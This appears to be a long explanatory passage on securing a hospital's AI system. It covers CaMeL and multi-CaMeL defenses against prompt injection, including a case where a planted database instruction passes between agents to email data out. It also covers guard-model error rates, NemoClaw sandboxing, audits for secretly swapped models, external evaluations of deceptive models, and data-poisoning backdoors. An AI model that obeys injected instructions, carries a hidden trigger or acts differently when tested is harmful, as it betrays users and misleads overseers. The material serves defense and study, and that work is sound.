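Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attackers' instructions planted in the material. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies, and got a less favorable result. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

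| Model and setting | Tasks solved when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the planner from the reading model stopped all but five of 622 attacks. Adding the policies stopped the other five, but the agent then solved only about half as many tasks. The test understates how much the policies help, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the user's task would never involve, so the separation alone was usually enough. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on cases like the other 47, where the plan already includes the call and only the policies can block the attack.

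The policies reduce task completion so much because some banking tasks require the agent to pay a bill using details from a file. A policy that rejects payment details from untrusted files makes those tasks impossible. The hospital could accept blocked tasks more easily than a business that wants full automation, since the pharmacist can send a refused email by hand.

CaMeL's tracking can also fail. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as private, and anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

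Randori is an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tags follow the data everywhere. Its planner first practises on made-up data, then writes a final program that can approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. Using GPT-5.2, Randori solved 36 of 48 banking tasks with its protections on. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. CaMeL had failed on the same task in its original tests. Its only other failure came from quoting a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Tracking can show where a text came from but not whether it is true. If the pharmacist tells the system to make the dose changes in the clinic's letter, it will also make the changes in a forged letter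 unless the dose rules or the pharmacist stop them.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but in larger systems, one agent often gives work to several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how an attack can pass between agents that CaMeL protects individually. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL treated this text as untrusted data until the coordinator put it into a message for a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planner added the email to the plan.

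Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two inputs. One holds the instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other holds data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read.

They tested this with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had passed between agents in this way.

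On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The task is difficult partly because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance. They also ran all these tests with CaMeL's policies off, and turning them on will probably lower the success rate further, as it did in the banking tests.

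The hospital already has some of this protection. The short form it sends to the closed model has no free-text field, so an instruction in a nurse's note can't pass from the open-weight model to the closed one.

### Guard models

A guard model screens another model's inputs or outputs against a policy. It might block a request for help making a poison, or flag a letter that seems to contain hidden instructions. Unlike a fixed rule, it can recognise a harmful request in wording that nobody anticipated. It can also block harmless text or miss harmful text, and an attacker can try different wordings until one gets through.

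Deployers have good reasons to run open-weight guards. A guard reads everything it screens, so a hospital that used an outside service would be sending out the records it wants to protect. As with any open-weight model, the hospital can also keep a tested version or retrain it. Many open guards are small and fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports typical response times of about 20 to 243 milliseconds for five established ones.

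That study also measured how often they were wrong. On clean text, Qwen3Guard 4B falsely flagged 4% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones, while Llama Guard 4 falsely flagged 7% and missed 38%. On the hardest of the study's three test sets, Qwen3Guard falsely flagged 1% of harmless items and missed 33% of harmful ones, while Llama Guard 4 falsely flagged 5% and missed 69%.

A false-alarm rate of 4% sounds low, but it matters a great deal when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a group of hospitals screens 10,000 requests a day, of which ten are harmful. The share of alarms that are real is

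harmful requests caught ÷ (harmful requests caught + false alarms)

For Qwen3Guard on clean text, that is 10 × 0.91 ÷ (10 × 0.91 + 9,990 × 0.04), or about 2%. The table gives the daily results for both guards.

| Guard and test set | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, clean text | 400 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 2.2% |
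| Qwen3Guard 4B, hardest of the three sets | 100 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, clean text | 699 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, hardest of the three sets | 500 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.6% |

Staff would need more than 13 hours a day to review the 400 false alarms in the first row at two minutes each. If the guard blocked those requests automatically, it would delay hundreds of ordinary medication checks.

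Everyday text could trigger far fewer false alarms. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), an older guard, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged an average of 0.06% of harmless queries about subjects such as maths and programming. At that rate, the hospitals would get about six false alarms a day. But hospital notes routinely mention overdoses, opioids and self-harm, so the hospitals can't assume their rate would be as low.

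Guards can also mistake harmless phrases for attacks. A doctor might ordinarily write "Ignore the previous prescription", but the phrase resembles an injected command. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of such attacks. The Granite guard's false-alarm rate rose from 1.77% with one suspicious word to 10.62% with three, and Llama Guard 4's rose from zero to 2.65%.

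Published miss rates may be too high because of labelling errors in the tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 apparent mistakes by a small open-weight guard. It attributes 77% of the misses to harmless items that the benchmark had labelled as harmful, but only 3% of the false alarms to labelling errors. The guard's own developers did the review, so the 77% needs an outside check, but the false alarms seem to be real.

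Guards can also fail almost completely on material unlike their training data. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested them on attacks against agents that browse the web, and in one test Prompt Guard 2, a small model built to detect injections, caught about 2%. The hospital could use a guard to flag suspicious letters, but it shouldn't rely on the guard as the only limit on any power it gives the system.

### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

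Deployers don't have to build all these limits themselves. They can use an agent runtime, which is software that runs an agent and controls what it can reach. For example, NVIDIA's open-source package NemoClaw runs agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes inside NVIDIA's runtime, OpenShell. The operator can connect the agent to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or to an open-weight model on local machines, so the same limits can apply to both kinds of model.

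NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes five layers of control. They cover which network addresses the agent can reach, which files it can read or change, what its processes can do, who can connect to the gateway, and which models the agent can use. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated area of the machine, and OpenShell enforces the network rules from outside the sandbox.

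When an agent at the hospital tries to upload a patient's record to an unfamiliar website, OpenShell checks the address and the program making the connection. It identifies the program by its location on the disk and a fingerprint of its contents, so an agent can't get around a rule by replacing an approved program with another. If the operator has turned on full inspection, OpenShell also checks the type of request, so the agent could read from the hospital's laboratory system but not delete results.

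No rule allows the unfamiliar website, so OpenShell blocks the connection and shows it to a human operator. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* explains that the operator sees the address, the program and, when available, the request type and path. The operator can approve or reject the request, or approve all waiting requests with one key and a confirmation. The operator doesn't see the data the agent wants to send, so this approval can't replace the pharmacist's check of the list. An approved address stays open until someone deletes the sandbox and creates a new one.

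The agent has placeholders instead of the real passwords for the services it uses, just as placeholders hid Alice's bank balance from the closed model. OpenShell substitutes the real passwords only after its checks succeed. It also records every decision to allow or deny a request.

Operators can change the network rules and the choice of model while an agent is running, but they have to create a new sandbox to change the limits on files and processes. NVIDIA also provides a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundaries. If it doesn't, the prover gives an example of a permitted action that falls outside them.

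How well these controls limit an agent depends on their settings. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, OpenShell's audit mode records forbidden requests but lets them through, so a deployer that tests its rules in this mode has to remember to switch to enforcement afterward. Without full inspection, OpenShell checks the destination and the program but not what the agent sends. NemoClaw's default setup also allows connections to several software download sites, and NVIDIA warns that some of these downloads could contain malicious code. The hospital would do better with the restricted setup and no web search.

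NemoClaw has weaknesses even when it is carefully configured. It can't apply its network rules to an agent started outside its gateway, and its scanner for leaked secrets misses those in simple encodings such as Base64. An intruder who took over the gateway could also get around many of the limits. NVIDIA's larger safety platform addresses part of this problem with Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate chip and sits on the machine's only path to the model.

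An undated copy of NemoClaw's documentation on Mintlify describes it as alpha software that is not ready for production. Before using it, a hospital should check whether that is still true and test the limits itself by trying to break them.

### Which limit stops which action

Even in a well-configured runtime, the general rules don't specify which doctor treats Margaret Ellis or how much warfarin is safe. A runtime that allows connections to the mail server may also allow an email to the wrong person. The hospital therefore needs to add its own rules.

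| What a model might try to do | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Open the record of a patient on another ward | The permission check |
| Send an extra email because of hidden text in a letter | Separating the planner from the reading model |
| Send the list to an address taken from a letter | CaMeL's policy, or the hospital's register of doctors |
| Raise the warfarin dose from 4 mg to 40 mg | The fixed dose rules |
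| Change the warfarin dose to 3 mg because of a forged letter | The pharmacist, if the change looks wrong |
| Upload the record to an unfamiliar website | The runtime's network rules |
| Delete a blood test result | A rule that allows only reading |
| Erase its own log | Isolation, with the log stored outside the sandbox |
| Answer a visitor's question about making a poison | The guard model, if it recognises the request |
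| Leave warfarin off the medication list | None of these |

The hospital can find a mistake like overlooking warfarin only by checking the model's work, because the mistake doesn't break any rule or involve a forbidden tool.

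## Testing a closed model from outside

The hospital can check its closed model only through a black-box audit, which means sending inputs and examining the outputs. It would need different tests to find out whether the service is running the model it advertises, whether that model has changed since the last check, and whether the model is good enough at spotting dangerous drug combinations.

### Is it the advertised model?

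A company that hosts a model can save money by quietly running a smaller one or by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. Asking the model what it is does little to reveal either change. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave their family name and developer correctly, but answered fewer than 5% of questions about size or quantization correctly. A hidden instruction telling the model that it was Llama often changed the family name it gave.

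Comparing many answers statistically works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a copy of the model they trusted and to the service they were auditing. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two honest copies give different answers. The test has to separate that ordinary variation from a real difference, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

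MMD² = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Gao and colleagues scored the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both had the same token. Suppose two trusted answers match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a trusted answer and a service answer also match at 60% on average, the measured difference between the two sets of answers is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.6), or zero. If they match at only 45%, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.45), or 0.3.

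To see whether a value of 0.3 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the value. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least that large, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap between different models, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

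### Different hosts, same name

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

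One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

A host could fail the test because of a programming mistake as well as deliberate cost-cutting. Failing also didn't prove that its answers were worse, since on coding problems the MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The hosts and models have changed since 2024. A deployer that rents an open-weight model should still test each host separately, and it can do so properly because it can download the weights and run its own trusted copy.

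The hospital has no such copy of its closed model, but it can compare the vendor's own service with the same model sold through a cloud company, or today's answers with last month's. Neither comparison would reveal whether the vendor had used a cheaper model everywhere from the start.

### How a provider could avoid detection

Cai and colleagues studied what a dishonest provider might do. One method is to answer most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. If s is the share of requests that get the cheaper model, the signal shrinks with its square:

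MMD² with mixing = s² × MMD² with full substitution

A provider that swaps one answer in five therefore reduces the 0.3 in the example to 0.012, a twenty-fifth of the original signal, while keeping a fifth of its savings.

Quantization can be hard to detect even without mixing. On smaller models stored at 8-bit precision, Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test usually had a power near 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. That is much worse than the 2024 median, which covered more models and several kinds of change. They also trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing style, but these did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantized version. In earlier work, such classifiers had identified different models with about 98% accuracy.

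A provider can also try to detect tests. If it recognises a well-known benchmark question, or "What model are you?", it can send that request to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. The hospital is fairly well protected against this because all its requests use the same short form, so an invented patient looks like any other. It should keep changing the invented patients, since the same prompt arriving every Monday is easy to recognise.

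Stronger tests use log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, but the provider decides whether to reveal them. In March 2025, OpenAI's service returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. Attestation could give firmer proof of which model is running, but only if the provider adopts sealed hardware.

### Newer tests

Several recent methods get more information from each answer by running the advertised model locally. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that collects one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy. It then ranks the service's words by their probability under the local model. If the two models are the same, every rank should occur equally often.

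An honest host may use a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or add its own default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit against a single reference setup can mistake such choices for a swapped model. Its method allows for these choices and is designed to detect a host that swaps the model for only a small share of answers. From the host, the auditor needs only the text of the answers. The auditor must also have the model's weights, so the hospital could use the method on a rented open-weight model but not on its closed one.

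*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an audit of model gateways flagged 78% of complete swaps to another model but only 8% of small changes in temperature. The audit also flagged 61% of changes to the same model's reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before answering. The hospital would want to know about those changes too, since a model that reasons less may miss more interactions.

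Two other methods could work on closed models. LLMmap uses eight specially written questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). But a dishonest provider could learn to recognise the questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a method that uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show users. This method suits customers who see only a fixed interface, but the paper's title indicates that they would need an auditor's help.

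### Has the model changed?

A vendor can change how it runs a model without changing the name or thinking of it as a new model. *Referential Security* argues that an evaluation is only useful if the service still has the configuration that the evaluators tested. This is easier for the hospital to check than the model's identity, because its own past results can serve as the reference. (It will usually hear about a planned replacement in advance.)

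A cheap way to notice small changes is to ask questions on which the model is almost evenly torn. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) calls these border inputs. At low temperatures, a tiny change in the model can completely change its answer to such a question. If a model gives two possible next tokens internal scores that differ by Δ, and the temperature is T, it chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

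1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

When two candidate tokens have equal scores, the model picks each one half the time. If an update raises one score by 0.05, that token's probability rises to 51% at a temperature of 1, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%.

The method finds border inputs by trial and error, then sends them again at intervals and compares the answers. The researchers report that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method. The hospital could use it to detect that something had changed overnight, but not whether the model had become better or worse at checking medicines.

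### How many cases does a test need?

To measure that, the hospital needs a fixed set of cases with answers its pharmacists have agreed on, which it sends to the model on a schedule. A small set will miss all but the largest drops in accuracy. If accuracy was p₁ in the earlier run and is p₂ now, a standard formula for the number of cases in each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

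The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a drop from 95% to 92% correct, n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055.

| Fall in accuracy | Cases needed in each run |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 432 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,055 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,146 |

These numbers assume that each run uses different cases. If the hospital uses the same cases both times, it can focus on those where the result changed. Suppose 4% go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, again a net fall of three points. The hospital then needs to test only about 436 cases (7.84 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0009). However, a dishonest provider could learn to recognise the reused cases.

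Getting the model's answers costs much less than preparing the test set. At $20 per 1,000 requests, the price assumed earlier for a large model, running 1,055 cases costs about $21. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to work out the right answer to each case, preparing the set takes 88 hours.

A hospital that tests a closed model every week at 5% significance should expect two or three false alarms a year, about half of which will wrongly indicate an improvement. Repeating a failed test before switching off the model would be sensible.

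### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. The company explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The earliest problem began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the errors, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

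A second fault, on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The third arose when engineers, trying to fix an older bug, removed a workaround they thought was no longer needed. This exposed a flaw in other software, which sometimes caused the model to drop the most likely next token from consideration.

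Users began complaining about Claude's output quality in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual ones, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marked it resolved on September 17.

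The hospital's scheduled test would probably have missed the early stage too. Of 1,055 requests in mid-August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had got all eight wrong, accuracy would have fallen only from 95% to about 94.2%, and a test would need around 13,800 cases in each run to detect that drop reliably. A weekly test could also have missed the worst hour.

Routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. A test sent in one sitting might therefore have gone almost entirely to faulty servers, or missed them all. Small batches spread over days and connections would give a fairer sample.

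Which service the hospital used to reach the model also mattered. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. A hospital that ran its tests through Anthropic's own service but sent its real lists through Bedrock would have tested a service with different faults from the one it relied on.

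Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting problems. The hospital could collect similar reports by giving its pharmacists a button to flag bad warnings and counting the reports each day. A sudden rise might reveal a fault between scheduled tests, although pharmacists can't report a missed interaction unless they notice it themselves.

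### Is it good enough for this hospital?

A high score on a public medical benchmark might help the hospital choose which models to try, but it can't show how well a model will do with the hospital's short form, which leaves out the diagnoses and gives only an age range. The model may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers during training.

Gao and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that ask for short answers, because people often use models for longer work such as writing code or summarising. In their audits, prompts about coding and general instructions exposed more differences between hosts than prompts to continue a Wikipedia passage, so a host could pass a test with one kind of prompt and fail with the other.

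A high average score can hide poor results on the cases that matter most. Suppose a model checks 1,000 old discharge lists and gets 950 right, or 95%. If 900 of the patients take only a few drugs and the model is right about 97% of them, they account for 873 of the correct answers. The other 77 come from the 100 patients with long lists and failing kidneys, so the model is right about only 77% of that group. The hospital should set a separate target for these patients and include enough of them in the test to tell whether the model meets it.

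It should also count missed interactions separately from false warnings, because a false warning usually takes a pharmacist a minute to deal with, while a missed interaction could cause a serious bleed. It has to set its own acceptable error rate before it sees the results, because that choice can't be left to a vendor or taken from a benchmark.

These tests cover only the cases the hospital thought to include. If nobody on the staff has seen a patient take a particular pair of drugs, the test set probably won't contain that pair.

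### What more access would reveal

A vendor's staff can see much that customers can't, including the model's full reasoning, its training data, earlier versions and the company's own test results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss important risks. Apollo is a safety organisation that sells monitoring software and wants inside access for itself, but its reasons are sound. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally before release. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to trouble. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

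On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can make them remove sensitive information.

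On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

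The writer SE Gyges argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic could withdraw its authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement addresses some of the concern about METR's independence, but not the concern about its authority, since METR can't make Anthropic do anything.

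### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access in September. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of four organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the four, agrees, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

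| Organisation | What it examines | A limit on its work or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers only that training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
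| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can ask both to remove confidential information, but both can explain publicly how the removals affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

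In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that talking to staff matters because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

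### What a customer can infer

The hospital can use these reports to learn about the company it depends on. If METR found that OpenAI's monitoring had missed serious misbehaviour during training, for example, the hospital would have good reason to give OpenAI's models fewer permissions. It can also see whether a vendor let outsiders look at uncomfortable evidence, and how much it asked them to leave out of their report.

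The hospital should be more cautious with a reassuring report, because its conclusion may rest on evidence that readers can't see, and it may cover models the hospital doesn't use. METR's November review, for instance, covered models from July. Before relying on such a report, the hospital should ask the vendor which version of the model the evaluators examined and whether the model has changed since.

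These assessments mostly test whether a model might deceive its developers or speed up dangerous research. None of them measures how well a model detects drug interactions, and they would not have shown a customer in August 2025 that its requests were going to the wrong servers.

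## Checking the open models and the software around them

The hospital can examine its open-weight model far more closely than its closed one because it has the model's weights. This is the best argument for Anjney Midha's claim that open systems are easier to trust. The hospital depends on that claim being true, since its open-weight model reads every patient's full record.

### What the downloaded weights allow

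The model file stays the same until the hospital changes it, so test results from March still apply to the same file in October. The software and chips that run the model can also slightly alter its answers, so the hospital should keep those fixed too. The hospital's engineers can test the model on the same 1,000 old records after every change, without an outside provider seeing the questions or learning to recognise them.

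The engineers can also see how close the model came to a different answer. Suppose it leaves donepezil off Margaret Ellis's list. They might find that, at the point where it stopped, the model gave "donepezil" a probability of 45% and ending the list 55%. A short program could send every case this close to the pharmacist. If the model keeps missing drugs that doctors have abbreviated, the engineers can train it on corrected examples, but they then have a new model and must repeat their tests.

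Without the training data, the hospital can't know whether the open model was trained thousands of times on an outdated dosing guide. No one can work out what the model will do by reading its weights, either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes ordinary program files, whose behaviour people can work out from the contents, from trained ones, whose behaviour they can't. A pharmacist can read a dose rule and say which prescriptions it will stop, but the hospital has to run cases through the open model to see how it behaves, much as with the closed one.

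Midha's claim is therefore well supported for consistency but much less so for safety. The hospital can be sure it has the same model as last month, but that model may have had a serious fault all along.

### Following a file back to its source

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people have done to it. The hospital could establish it like this.

1. The engineers download the weights from the developer's own page and compute the file's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that sealed machines use to identify programs. If it matches the hash on the developer's page, the file arrived unaltered. But an intruder who controlled the page could have replaced both.
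2. They check the developer's signature, if there is one. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. It doesn't show that the model is any good, or that nobody has stolen the key.
3. They make sure the file contains only numbers. Some older formats can also carry program code, which runs as soon as a computer loads the model. In February 2024, researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code of this kind, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.
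4. They write a bill of materials, a list of everything in the system with its version and hash. It covers the base model, any later training data and the software that runs the model. The list proves nothing by itself, since its author can leave things out, but it lets the hospital check within minutes whether it uses a part that someone has just found to be dangerous.
5. They store a clean copy and compute the hash again each time the server starts, in case someone has swapped the file since.

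The chain is strong until the engineers train the model on 2,000 of the hospital's corrected lists. Training changes the model's numbers, so the new file's hash doesn't match any the developer published. An outsider can't confirm the file's history by repeating the training either, because two runs on the same data don't normally produce identical files. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that even with a perfect hash match, no one can tell from the hash whether a model came from the training its paperwork describes.

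Compression also gives the file a new hash, but the hospital has a better chance of checking the compressed file. Simple conversions usually produce the same output from the same input, so a second engineer can repeat the conversion from the original weights, with the same tool and settings, and compare the results. Methods that rely on sample text or random choices are harder to check because the second engineer also needs the same text or choices.

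Checking a model is much harder when several strangers have modified it. One person might retrain it, another merge the result with a different model, and a third compress the merged model. Cesarano and Monperrus found that the main systems for recording software's origins can't represent a history with several parent models and several organisations. Such histories are common. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on China, reports that developers had published over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026. The hospital would do better to start from the developer's original weights, do its own training and compression, and sign and record each stage.

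Even with good records, parts that worked together can stop doing so. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for one job, depends on the base model it was trained with. If the hospital updated the base model and kept the old adapter, the system might run without an error message but list fewer drugs. No standard tool tracks that dependence, so the hospital has to test the whole system after changing any part.

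### A base model that nobody mentioned

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built its 2026 coding model on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi and didn't disclose this at first. Customers used the model as a service, so they had no weights to compare with Kimi's.

Three companies, Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, supplied documents and briefings to a congressional investigation. The resulting November report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The report is not neutral about Chinese models (its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative"), but a customer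 would have the same trouble tracing an undisclosed base model from any other country.

Suppose a supplier sold the hospital a record-reading model as its own work, without disclosing the base model. Patients' records would still stay in the building, and the hospital's tests of the finished model would still be valid. But if researchers reported a flaw in the base model, the hospital wouldn't know that the warning applied to its system. Its bill of materials would be wrong about the model's origin. The hospital might also unknowingly break the base model's licence, since some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

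The hospital should require the supplier to name the base model and its hash in the contract. If the hospital has the weights, it can also check the claim by comparing them with those of published models. Further training usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a close match would be strong evidence of where the model came from. The hospital can't make this comparison for its closed model, so it has to rely on what the vendor says.

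### Planted triggers

A developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, can train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. In the hospital, a model with a backdoor might leave out the blood thinner when the record mentions a certain clinic, but copy every other list correctly.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find this. If the clinic's name appears in one record in 100,000, the chance that a test of 1,055 records includes it is

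1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,055

or about 1%. Someone who planned the attack would probably choose a phrase that never occurs in normal records at all, and add it to a chosen patient's file when the time came.

Planting a trigger takes less material than researchers had assumed. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the data, which would have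 made large models much harder to poison.

The researchers chose a simple effect that does little harm. They didn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to omit one drug convincingly, or that the trigger would survive all the further training that commercial models go through. But the result gives the hospital a reason to guard its own training examples, because anyone who can edit those 2,000 corrected lists is better placed to tamper with the model than a stranger who posts documents on the web and hopes a developer collects them.

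Having a model's weights does help when looking for backdoor triggers. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that works without knowing the trigger in advance. A model with a backdoor tends to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests pieces of those fragments as possible triggers, looking for unusual patterns in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. Microsoft reported a low false-alarm rate on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

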